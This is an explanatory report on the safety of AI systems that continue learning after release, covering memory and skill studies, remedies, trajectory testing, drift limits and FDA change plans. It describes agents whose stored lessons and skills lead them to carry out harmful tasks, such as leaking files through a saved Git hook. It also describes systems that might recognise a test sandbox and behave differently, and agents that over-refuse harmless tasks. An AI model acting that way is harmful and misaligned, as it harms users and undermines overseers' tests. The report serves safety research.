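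In the first experiment, the agents built up their memories in advance and kept them fixed during the tests. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest increase for any model was 14 points. On the web tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, the increases ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points. The consistency of the increases is more impressive than the size of most of them. Several of the agents were already unsafe before they had any memories. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, carried out 65 per cent of the BrowserART tasks without them.

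In the second experiment, the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, and the researchers tested them every 20 steps on household tasks and every ten on web tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. In a longer run of more than 800 steps with one model, the rate rose slowly from about 52 to over 55 per cent. That is about 20 more failures among 657 test cases, which is weak evidence that safety keeps declining but stronger evidence that the agent does not recover by itself. The early rise is the more useful finding for developers, because if they first checked safety after several hundred tasks, most of the increase would already have happened.

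Stored lessons also make a prompt longer, and long prompts can degrade a model's performance whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by removing the lessons and padding the standing instructions to keep the prompt the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART was 37 per cent without memory, 51 per cent with lessons and 38 per cent with padding. Results for the other models they checked were similar, so the increase probably came from the content of the lessons. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe.

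The lessons all described how to complete tasks, and none included a good reason to stop. Three paid annotators read cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the lesson supplied a general routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is harmless in one setting and hazardous in another, such as lighting a flame. In some cases, though, the lesson had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it used to fail. These made up 38.9 per cent of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in skill, as with the phishing page.

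Real users would also make some harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. When the agents stored only examples of carrying out these tasks, their safety deteriorated further. When they stored refusals, alone or alongside the other examples, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also refused some harmless tasks and so completed fewer of them.

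### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

In these experiments, someone still had to make a harmful request. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent that has once done something harmful will do it again for an innocent user. They studied skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves after one task and follows in later ones.

One example concerns Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. A user asks a coding agent to write a hook that sends private settings files to an outside server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard hooks. The agent finds the saved procedure, follows it and leaks the files. Without the saved procedure, it handles the same request safely.

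The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones, and each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. Between tasks, the researchers deleted everything except the agent's library of skills. They had checked that an agent with an empty library did no harm on the harmless tasks, so any harm in the last session very probably came through the library. *SEABench* found that the 2025 study lacked this kind of causal link.

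The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and two other agents with several methods of writing skills, 21 combinations in all. People use all four agents in practice, but the researchers ran them on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved one, and 15 did harm in the final session. The other six had unsafe skills in their libraries but caused no measured harm. One method, SkillOpt, caused no harm with any of the four agents by the main judge's count. With one agent, though, SkillOpt had written very general unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved, so a change in how that agent searches its library might be enough to cause harm.

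When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience is enough to make agents less safe, because the two teams measured different things. Harmless experience seems to make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request, but to have little effect on how safely it handles a harmless one. In a follow-up on two of the combinations, however, harm was 16 per cent with no malicious tasks, 35.3 per cent after three and 41.3 per cent after nine. The low average may therefore hide some combinations in which harmless experience alone leads to harm.

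The follow-up also varied when the malicious tasks appeared. When they came first, the agents did harm in 40.7 per cent of the harmless tasks during the learning period, compared with 19.8 per cent when they came last. Harm in the final session was similar in both cases. An unsafe skill that enters the library early has more chances to do damage before anybody removes it, so a long revision lag allows more harm.

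### How well an agent chooses its own updates

All of these agents use a score to decide which changes to keep. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested how well such scores predict later results. They measured skill at simulated trading, not safety, but choosing among candidate updates works the same way.

Each agent went through five learning episodes. The researchers froze a copy of its memories or skills before the first episode and after each one, and tested every copy on tasks from which the agent could not learn. In one set of trials, the agent spent two episodes learning one type of trading and then three on unrelated types, which showed whether new learning damaged what it had learned earlier.

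SkillOpt, which had caused no harm with any agent in the skill experiments, did well here on average. On new tasks similar to those it had practised, it scored 0.76 points above an agent that learned nothing. Its performance fell on slightly fewer paths, 20.8 per cent against 23.6 per cent for that agent. But its worst losses were much larger, averaging 12.7 points over the worst tenth of paths, against 7.5 for the agent that learned nothing. A developer who looked only at the average score, or at how often performance fell, would have missed this. Some of the loss is noise, since the agent that learned nothing also got worse on many paths, so the comparison between the two matters more than either agent's loss alone.

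The researchers then examined how an agent chooses which updates to keep. The agent proposed several versions of a skill, tested them and kept one or none. When the researchers later tried all the versions on fresh tasks, the agent's own test agreed with the results in 56.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Stricter acceptance rules did not improve this agreement, which was 55.8 per cent, and made the agent safer mainly by making it change less. They halved the share of harmful updates it accepted, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of cases in which it passed over a better version from zero to 16.5 per cent.

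A score that predicts what it measures this poorly is a weak basis for judging safety, which it does not measure. Trading results are noisy, however, and an agent that repairs software may get clearer feedback about which changes help.

### How far the remedies go

Mao and colleagues built a remedy, SafeEvolve, that acts at both moments Chen and colleagues identify. When an agent writes a skill, a second model looks for unsafe steps and a third deletes or narrows them, without adding any text. When the agent later searches its library, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk. It retires a skill once enough harm follows from its use. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks. The team compared both versions with two existing security tools and with a third version that judged skills only by usefulness.

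| Remedy | Tasks with harm in the final session | Harmless tasks completed in the final session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness checks only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

This is a larger success than any single instruction achieved for memory or workflow in 2025. The ranking among the better remedies is much less certain. The figures come from one agent with two methods of writing skills, or 150 final tasks, and SafeEvolve's lead over SecureClaw is a single task. SecureClaw, an ordinary set of security rules, let the agent finish far more of its work. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills in only 8.7 per cent of final tasks, against 24.7 per cent with SecureClaw. Even the usefulness checks removed more than half of the harm,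 which suggests that many unsafe skills were also poor ones. No remedy did much about the original malicious requests. The agent carried out 70.4 per cent of them without protection and 66 per cent with SafeEvolve.

For changes in weights, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes a method that identifies the "safety circuit", the part of the network that handles safety, and limits how far self-training can shift it while the rest of the model goes on learning. The paper reports that this preserves safety better than training on explicit safety examples, with less computing and little loss of ability. The method resembles the penalty that kept a small model from learning to cheat in the persona experiments. Both tie new training to an earlier state of the model and assume that state was safe enough to keep.

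Shao and colleagues also recommend that developers log every change an agent makes to itself, test changed parts before they go live, and keep earlier versions known to be safe so that they can roll back. It is hard to know what to roll back, however. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how a flawed record of one task can turn into a skill, the skill can produce training data, and the data can shape several later models. Deleting the record then leaves the skill, data and models in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these, or on testing an agent again after it has resumed learning. In the shoe shop, the manager could delete the note about refunds on Wednesday and see the agent pass every test. But if the agent had already written a skill for "difficult customers" on Tuesday night, the refunds could start again the next time a customer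 lost his temper.

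## Proposals for testing a system that keeps learning after release

The shoe shop manager could not tell from Wednesday's tests what his agent might learn from another month of customers. To answer such questions, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system's behaviour changes as it gathers experience, as well as how it behaves at release.

### Profiles and trajectories

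A learning system has an internal state, which includes its weights, its stored memory and the conversation so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues write *z* for the state after turn *t* of session *s*, and describe the system's answer *y* to a request *x* as a random draw from the distribution

*p(y | z₍s,t₎, x)*

In a frozen system, the same request always has the same odds of producing a given response because *z* never changes, but in a learning system those odds can differ from day to day or between users.

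The state is too large to compare across systems, so the group summarises it in a behavioural profile. This is a short list of scores for capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or tell the truth). Psychologists similarly describe a person by traits instead of by everything that has happened to her. The trajectory is the series of profiles that a copy passes through after release.

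The profile leaves out single facts, such as a memorised password, as well as the tools and permissions a user grants. An assistant can therefore become more dangerous when its owner connects it to her bank account, even if its profile stays the same.

### From a sandbox run to a decision to stop learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to build two tools. The first is a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives many copies of a system long histories of experience. Evaluators can script the inputs, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals they switch learning off, test each copy and switch learning on again. The second tool is a predictive monitor, a model trained on the sandbox records. It uses a copy's current state and likely next interactions to forecast the copy's later profile, with a margin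 of error.

Suppose a company sells small businesses a bookkeeping assistant that sorts receipts and queries doubtful expenses. Each copy learns from its owner's corrections. In this invented example, the assistant sorts 82 per cent of receipts correctly at release and queries 95 per cent of doubtful expenses. The company decides that every copy must query at least 80 per cent of doubtful expenses.

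1. In the sandbox, 200 copies each work for a simulated owner through 500 corrections. Some owners welcome queries, and others tell the assistant to stop asking.
2. After every 50 corrections, testers pause learning and give each copy 100 receipts and 100 doubtful expenses. After 300 corrections a typical copy sorts 93 per cent correctly and queries 90 per cent. Copies with impatient owners sort just as well but query only 61 per cent.
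3. The testers train a monitor on the records of 150 copies and check it on the other 50. About nine in ten of its "90 per cent" ranges contain the true later score, so its stated uncertainty is roughly right.
4. After release, a café owner makes 120 corrections, many of them telling the assistant not to ask about meals. Her copy still queries 88 per cent of doubtful expenses. The monitor forecasts 78 per cent after another 100 corrections, with a range of 70 to 86. That puts the chance of falling below 80 at about two in three.
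5. The company has agreed in advance to stop learning when this chance exceeds one in ten. It freezes the café's copy and deletes the rules about meals before it lets learning resume.

A trigger tied to the current score would not have gone off at 88 per cent. The forecast gives the company some of the lead time that the Thames planners get from their tide record. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this kind of automatic stop a circuit-breaker. They also suggest gated adaptation, which prevents a system from gathering experience beyond the point where forecasts stop being reliable.

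How often testers pause the learning to test a system affects which failures they catch. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that frequent testing of small networks reveals catastrophic drops in performance just after a switch to a new task. A tester who waits until the network has finished the new task can miss these drops. But frequent testing requires many more test answers. The bookkeeping sandbox needs 400,000 if testers pause every 50 corrections, and 20 million if they pause after each one.

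The simulated histories also have to resemble real ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that testers vary how often users repeat themselves, the order in which they disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings, and that providers report which set-up they tested. Even so, months of real use may be hard to imitate. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues discuss a doubt raised by the researcher Alex Mallen. They explain that testers may be able to build a memory as large as a real one, but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form in it over months. For example, the café owner may have stopped wanting queries after a bad week with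 an inspector, and a simulation might not include that week.

The monitors are less developed than the sandboxes. The working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and others that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within a conversation. Predicting how behaviour will shift over a year of stored memories or changing weights is much harder.

### Why forecasts may fail

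The monitor assumes that two nearly identical copies with nearly identical experiences will end up behaving alike. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. If a difference doubles every *d* conversations, a forecast remains useful for about

*horizon = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)*

If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 points that doubles every 20 conversations, and the tolerable error is 10 points, the forecast is useful for about 133 conversations. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends this only to about 199. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that all three kinds of continual learning could behave this way, and that randomness in the system would not prevent it.

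They also warn that a system may have several attractors, end states that each draw in the copies that start near them. Their example is the Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into one depending on where it starts. The bookkeeping assistant could have two attractors. A copy that learns early to stop asking gets few chances to find out that a query was welcome, so it asks even less. Another copy queries an invoice in its first week, saves its owner a fine and keeps asking. If every simulated owner in the sandbox is patient, the testers will see only the second outcome.

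Evaluators could show chaos with one pair of runs that start almost identically and then diverge, and another attractor with one run that settles somewhere new. They would still need to repeat the runs to rule out ordinary randomness in the model's answers. Proving that neither problem exists would require a guarantee about every state the system could reach, including those it never visited in the sandbox.

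If 1,000 independent sandbox runs, drawn from the same mix of experiences as real use, all end well, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of real copies will go wrong. If a million users each have a copy, up to about 3,000 copies could still go wrong. This estimate does not cover attackers, who can search for inputs that the sandbox missed.

Developers may be able to avoid both obstacles through design. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together whenever they receive the same input:

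*distance between U(a) and U(b) ≤ k × distance between a and b, with k < 1*

Under a contractive learning rule, small differences shrink, and two copies given the same long run of inputs end up in nearly the same state, even if they started in different ones. But the effects of early experience also fade, and people want a learning assistant partly because it remembers. Pacchiardi and colleagues list contractive rules as a promising direction for research and do not claim to have a general-purpose system that uses them. They also admit that adoption would be voluntary, and they leave how to require such designs to later work.

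### Objections to trajectory testing

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept the possibility that every useful general-purpose learner will be chaotic or have several attractors, whatever its designers do. They say that only experiments on today's systems can settle the question. That is a good reason to run the experiments, though it doesn't suggest they will turn out well.

Another objection is that older research on learning systems already solves this problem by running a full set of tests after each lesson. This can work when the job is narrow. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, compares each update with the starting version, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of lesson order from chance. The group replies that nobody could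 run full tests after each lesson for an assistant with millions of copies and no fixed list of tasks. Comparing each update with the starting version would still be useful in a sandbox, because a copy can get slightly worse at every update without any single step looking alarming.

The group would also keep existing output filters for plainly harmful text, but these may miss new abilities or tendencies that a system develops, or catch them too late. Developers tune today's monitors to the released version, so a monitor may also flag requests that the system has since learned to handle well.

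Another objection is that companies already explore how a model might change, by retraining it and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that these methods have the same aim as their proposal but ignore information about how people will use the system. A further objection is that users build so many different agents from one model that nobody can test them all anyway. Pacchiardi and colleagues largely concede this, and add that these agents already learn within a session, so trajectory testing would be part of any solution.

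### Drift limits, update logs and expiry dates

In the January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez, who later co-wrote the trajectory paper, suggests rules that a regulator could impose on a learning system. He considers none of these rules fully developed, but developers could build a simple version of each now.

| Measure | A version possible now | What is missing |
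|---|---|---|
| Drift limits | Test again when scores on a fixed set of questions move too far from those at release | A measure of distance that matches danger |
| Update logs | Record every stored note and all data used to change the weights | A way to read what a change in the weights has taught the model |
| Separation of stable and learning parts | Freeze the weights and let the system learn only through a text memory | A way to protect safety training inside weights that keep changing |
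| Continuous certification | Send a regulator the results of regular automatic tests | Thorough tests that are cheap enough to run constantly |
| Periods of validity | Put an expiry date on each evaluation | A method for calculating the date |

For drift limits, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the LessWrong sequence, sketches a version that works on the model's text directly. The developer keeps the released model and measures how far the updated model's choice of words departs from it. When the total passes a threshold, the released model takes over the writing. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two models that give each possible answer *y* the probabilities *p(y)* now and *q(y)* at release, it is

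*D = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))*

This distance is a poor guide to danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a model used to obey 1 per cent of dangerous requests and now obeys 10 per cent, *D* on those requests is about 0.14. If it used to open half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and now says "Hello" 90 per cent of the time, *D* is about 0.37. A limit loose enough to allow the change in greeting would also allow the increase in dangerous requests obeyed. Separate limits on specific behaviours would avoid this problem, but only for behaviours that someone had thought to include.

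Update logs would help after an accident, when investigators need to know whether the fault came from the original training, from later learning or from both. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a model that its original developer trained not to discriminate and that a software firm then adapted. An insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. A court would have to divide the blame among the three, and without a log it could hardly tell who had changed what.

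Separating the stable parts from the learning parts is easiest when all learning goes into text. A developer can then delete the memory and return to the tested system. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, though, because the agents in the previous section became less cautious without any change to their weights. Learning goes beyond text in Google's experimental Titans design, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes. A small module changes its weights during use while the main model stays frozen.

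Continuous certification would require regulators to have access to the system for as long as people use it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on testing AI agents, found that few papers on regulation offer a tool for monitoring systems in use. It describes how to link monitoring records to regulatory claims as an open design question. If every user's copy is different, close monitoring also means inspecting people's private assistants, which Wilf-Townsend expects to raise serious privacy concerns.

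An expiry date is the hardest measure to justify, although it is the simplest to write into a rule. Calendar time is also a poor measure of change, because one copy may learn more in a busy day than another does in a year. A limit on the number of updates or corrections would be tied more closely to what causes the change. In the bookkeeping example, the sandbox ran for 500 corrections, so the company has no evidence about how the system behaves after more than that.

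### When a test becomes a lesson

In a 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan also warned that a learning system may adapt to its tests, especially if the results feed back into its learning. She worried about cost as well. In one of her scenarios, every company in the Fortune 500 runs its own model that updates every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day.

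Testers can prevent a system from learning the test questions by switching learning off in the sandbox, or by testing a duplicate and then deleting it so that the copy in use never sees them. But if developers keep only the learning methods that produce good test results, they still select for passing the tests, even though no copy remembers them. A system might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there, a risk that Pacchiardi and colleagues want designers to plan for.

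Chan points to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent situations alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and testers can check this even after a change in the laws makes the old correct answers out of date. Testers can also produce many new pairs of questions, which makes the test harder to memorise. But a model that consistently obeys dangerous requests would also pass. Chan said in 2025 that nobody had yet applied the method to continual learning and that it would probably not be enough.

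Barez also proposes checking the model's internal features after each batch of updates. If researchers knew which features make a model refuse requests, they could check that those features were still there, and might detect a loss before the model's behaviour changed. The owl experiments offer some support, since measurements of the models' internal activity still showed a preference that their answers no longer revealed. However, existing methods describe a fixed network, and Barez says there are no mature tools for following a feature through millions of updates.

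### Who trains the model last

Today, developers do safety training near the end of training, and nothing users do afterwards changes the weights. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage and argue that continual learning would end it. Learning during use would in effect be another stage of training, aimed at success in the assigned job and using material that nobody had selected for safety. They compare it to how someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about how she spends her time.

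Learning after release would weaken the filtering of training data, as well as make tests before release less informative. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but a model that learns in use can pick it up later. A filter could screen new material, but an attacker could supply dangerous material in pieces that each look harmless. By contrast, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the whole dataset before training begins.

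The argument is strongest for updates that nobody can read and that are unbounded, meaning they can take the model any distance from the tested version. It is much weaker for notes in plain text, because a filter can check what the system has stored. Developers could also recover some of the advantage by regularly giving the model a little more safety training. Subramani and colleagues mention a proposed protocol that does this every day before the model returns to use. Safety training would then be the latest training each day's copy had received, although somebody would still have to test whether it had worked.

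### The case that frontier models will stay testable

The leading companies may never release the kind of system these proposals are meant to test. Having a model keep learning in its weights after release is still at the research stage, and Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that it might never happen. Catastrophic forgetting remains a serious obstacle. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Google's recent designs probably just make a model forget a little less.

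Companies may also have little need for models that keep learning after release. A frozen model with a long context and a good text memory can already adapt to its user, and Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger versions of today's systems to become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do. Frozen releases also have commercial advantages. Companies can roll them back more easily, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and users cannot corrupt the weights for everyone else.

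Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release models with unbounded, unreadable updates. They think a company might plausibly keep such a model mostly for itself and regularly release frozen snapshots, as fast as it could test them. Each snapshot would replace the one before, so the existing routine of train, freeze, test and release would continue.

Developers may not keep model weights frozen after release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post by Samuel Knoche, argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. If freely available models learn better than frozen ones, commercial developers will be under pressure to follow. The hardest research may also require changes to the weights. The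 researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a model could hold entire new fields of knowledge in its context alone.

Discrete releases can also leave little time for tests. The coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), calculates that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days so far in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. Many of these releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier models, which may need less new testing. But under the snapshot arrangement, the company's own staff would be working with the learner itself, which would have changed since the testers received the last snapshot.

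## How the US Food and Drug Administration approves changes to medical AI in advance

Most rules proposed for systems that learn after release are still untried, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

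### From locked devices to change plans

With some exceptions, American law treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through a review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need a more demanding approval based on clinical evidence.

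In these reviews, the FDA examines a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new application. That is reasonable for a hip implant, but an AI program could improve every few months as hospitals supply new data, and each improvement would have to wait for a review. Manufacturers therefore sold "locked" devices, whose algorithms cannot change, according to Healthcare Dive. A locked algorithm is the medical equivalent of a frozen model, while an adaptive algorithm keeps changing during use.

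In a discussion paper in April 2019, the FDA suggested that manufacturers specify the types of change they expected and the methods for making them. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, manufacturers would also be responsible for how their systems performed in practice, and a new intended use would restart the approval process. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no further application for a change that follows an approved plan. The section covers all kinds of devices and plans are optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

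The agency published draft guidance for AI in April 2023 and a final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that December twelvemonth, more than five years after the discussion paper. It issued a further version in August 2025, and the summary of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same kind of plan. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way of meeting the statute. (The European Union has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.)

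### What goes into a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model on data from new patients to make it more accurate, adapt it to another brand of scanner, or improve it for a group of patients about whom it originally had too little data. The description also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device.

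The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain and test the model, and release the new version. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model, and those data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed.

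The protocol must also commit the manufacturer to recording a failed test and withholding the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file.

Finally, in the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together, because changes that look good separately can do harm in combination. This happened with the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

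### Changes that need a new review

Before releasing a change, the manufacturer has to check that the plan lists the change and that it made and tested the change as the protocol requires. If either condition isn't met, it will probably need a new application. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer changes software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the change, but the manufacturer must apply again because it didn't use the agreed method to establish the correct answers for its test.

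In another example, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new review, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. Changing the plan usually requires a new review. Each plan has a version number, which the agency cites in its authorisation letter. The section on tracking versions was new in the final guidance, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024).

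The guidance allows for automatic updates, which software makes without human review, but sets no general standard for approving them. The FDA says it will consider the risks and benefits of each device and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change and discuss such updates with the agency before applying.

Updates can also differ between hospitals or between patients. The plan should then explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling should describe the version each site has. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder and installs the result only at the sites concerned. This could make the device more accurate there, but makes monitoring harder, because a good average across all hospitals can hide a decline at one of them.

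### An invented example: retraining an X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays of adults. The company's plan lets it retrain the program every quarter on new X-rays from adults. The company can release the new version if it flags at least 90 per cent of the broken wrists (its sensitivity) and clears at least 85 per cent of the unbroken ones (its specificity) in a held-out set of 400 broken and 1,000 unbroken wrists. The figures are invented.

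| Version | Broken wrists flagged | Unbroken wrists cleared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 368 of 400 (92%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | Authorised with the plan |
| January: retrained | 376 of 400 (94%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | Permitted |
| April: retrained again | 384 of 400 (96%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) | Refused |
| July: extended to children | No agreed test | No agreed test | Outside the plan |

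The company does not need to ask the FDA before it releases the January version, updates the labelling and tells users. The April version finds more fractures than any earlier version, but it wrongly flags 170 unbroken wrists, up from 130 in January. The company must record the failure and keep the January version in use. The July change needs a new application however well the program does on the held-out set, which contains no children. The growing parts of children's bones can look like fractures.

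The company applies the test itself in January and April, so the plan protects patients only as well as the test does. On a set of 400 broken wrists, a version that would flag only 89 per cent of fractures in the long run has a better than one in four chance of reaching 90 per cent by luck. If the company tests several candidates and releases one that passes, that version may be substandard. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will limit what developers learn about the data from repeated results.

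### A real update: Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the company IMVARIA made under such a plan. Its program, Fibresolve, examines chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from other lung diseases. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when that information is missing.

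The new version had to meet the same standards as the original, with sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent, by margins large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. The sensitivity floor is low, but doctors use Fibresolve as an aid before they turn to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The plan also required evidence that the new version was not ten or more percentage points worse than the old one.

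IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. These gains may be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because the interval ruled out a loss of ten points. The case shows a plan working as intended for one modest change, though most of the people who reported the results work for IMVARIA.

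### How often manufacturers use plans

Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, covers 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

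The letter also examined the information available about the 43 plans. That information included a list of changes for 90 per cent of them, a protocol for 83 per cent, user notification arrangements for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. Eglovitch's account gives no figure for monitoring.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. That is about 4 per cent of the 870 radiology AI devices in the data, although many of those reached the market before plans existed. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a preset amount of drift that would lead to retraining. Manufacturers may have included these in the full plans, which can contain trade secrets, but doctors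 and patients cannot check.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to using them have not yet been identified. Timing probably explains part of the low use, because the FDA issued its final guidance two years into the three-year period they studied. A plan also requires the manufacturer to do work upfront on changes it may never make.

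Some companies would prefer to avoid the initial review. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt certain radiology programs from 510(k) review. It denied the petition on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims.

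### When the patients change and the software does not

In 2019 Babic and colleagues objected in the journal Science that the distinction between locked and adaptive software misidentifies where the risk lies. A locked program always gives the same answer for the same image, but its accuracy can still fall when patients or medical practice change. A regulator that focuses on changes to the software could miss that decline.

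Fibresolve shows how large the effect could be. Both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8 per cent among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal. If doctors began scanning people earlier in the disease, the program would probably miss a larger share of cases, even though its software had not changed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues treat their results for such subgroups as exploratory, so the exact figure is uncertain. Their test also could not have detected a recent change in patients, because it used cases that registries and trials collected between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same old cases allows a fair comparison between them, but gives little evidence of how either performs in a hospital today.

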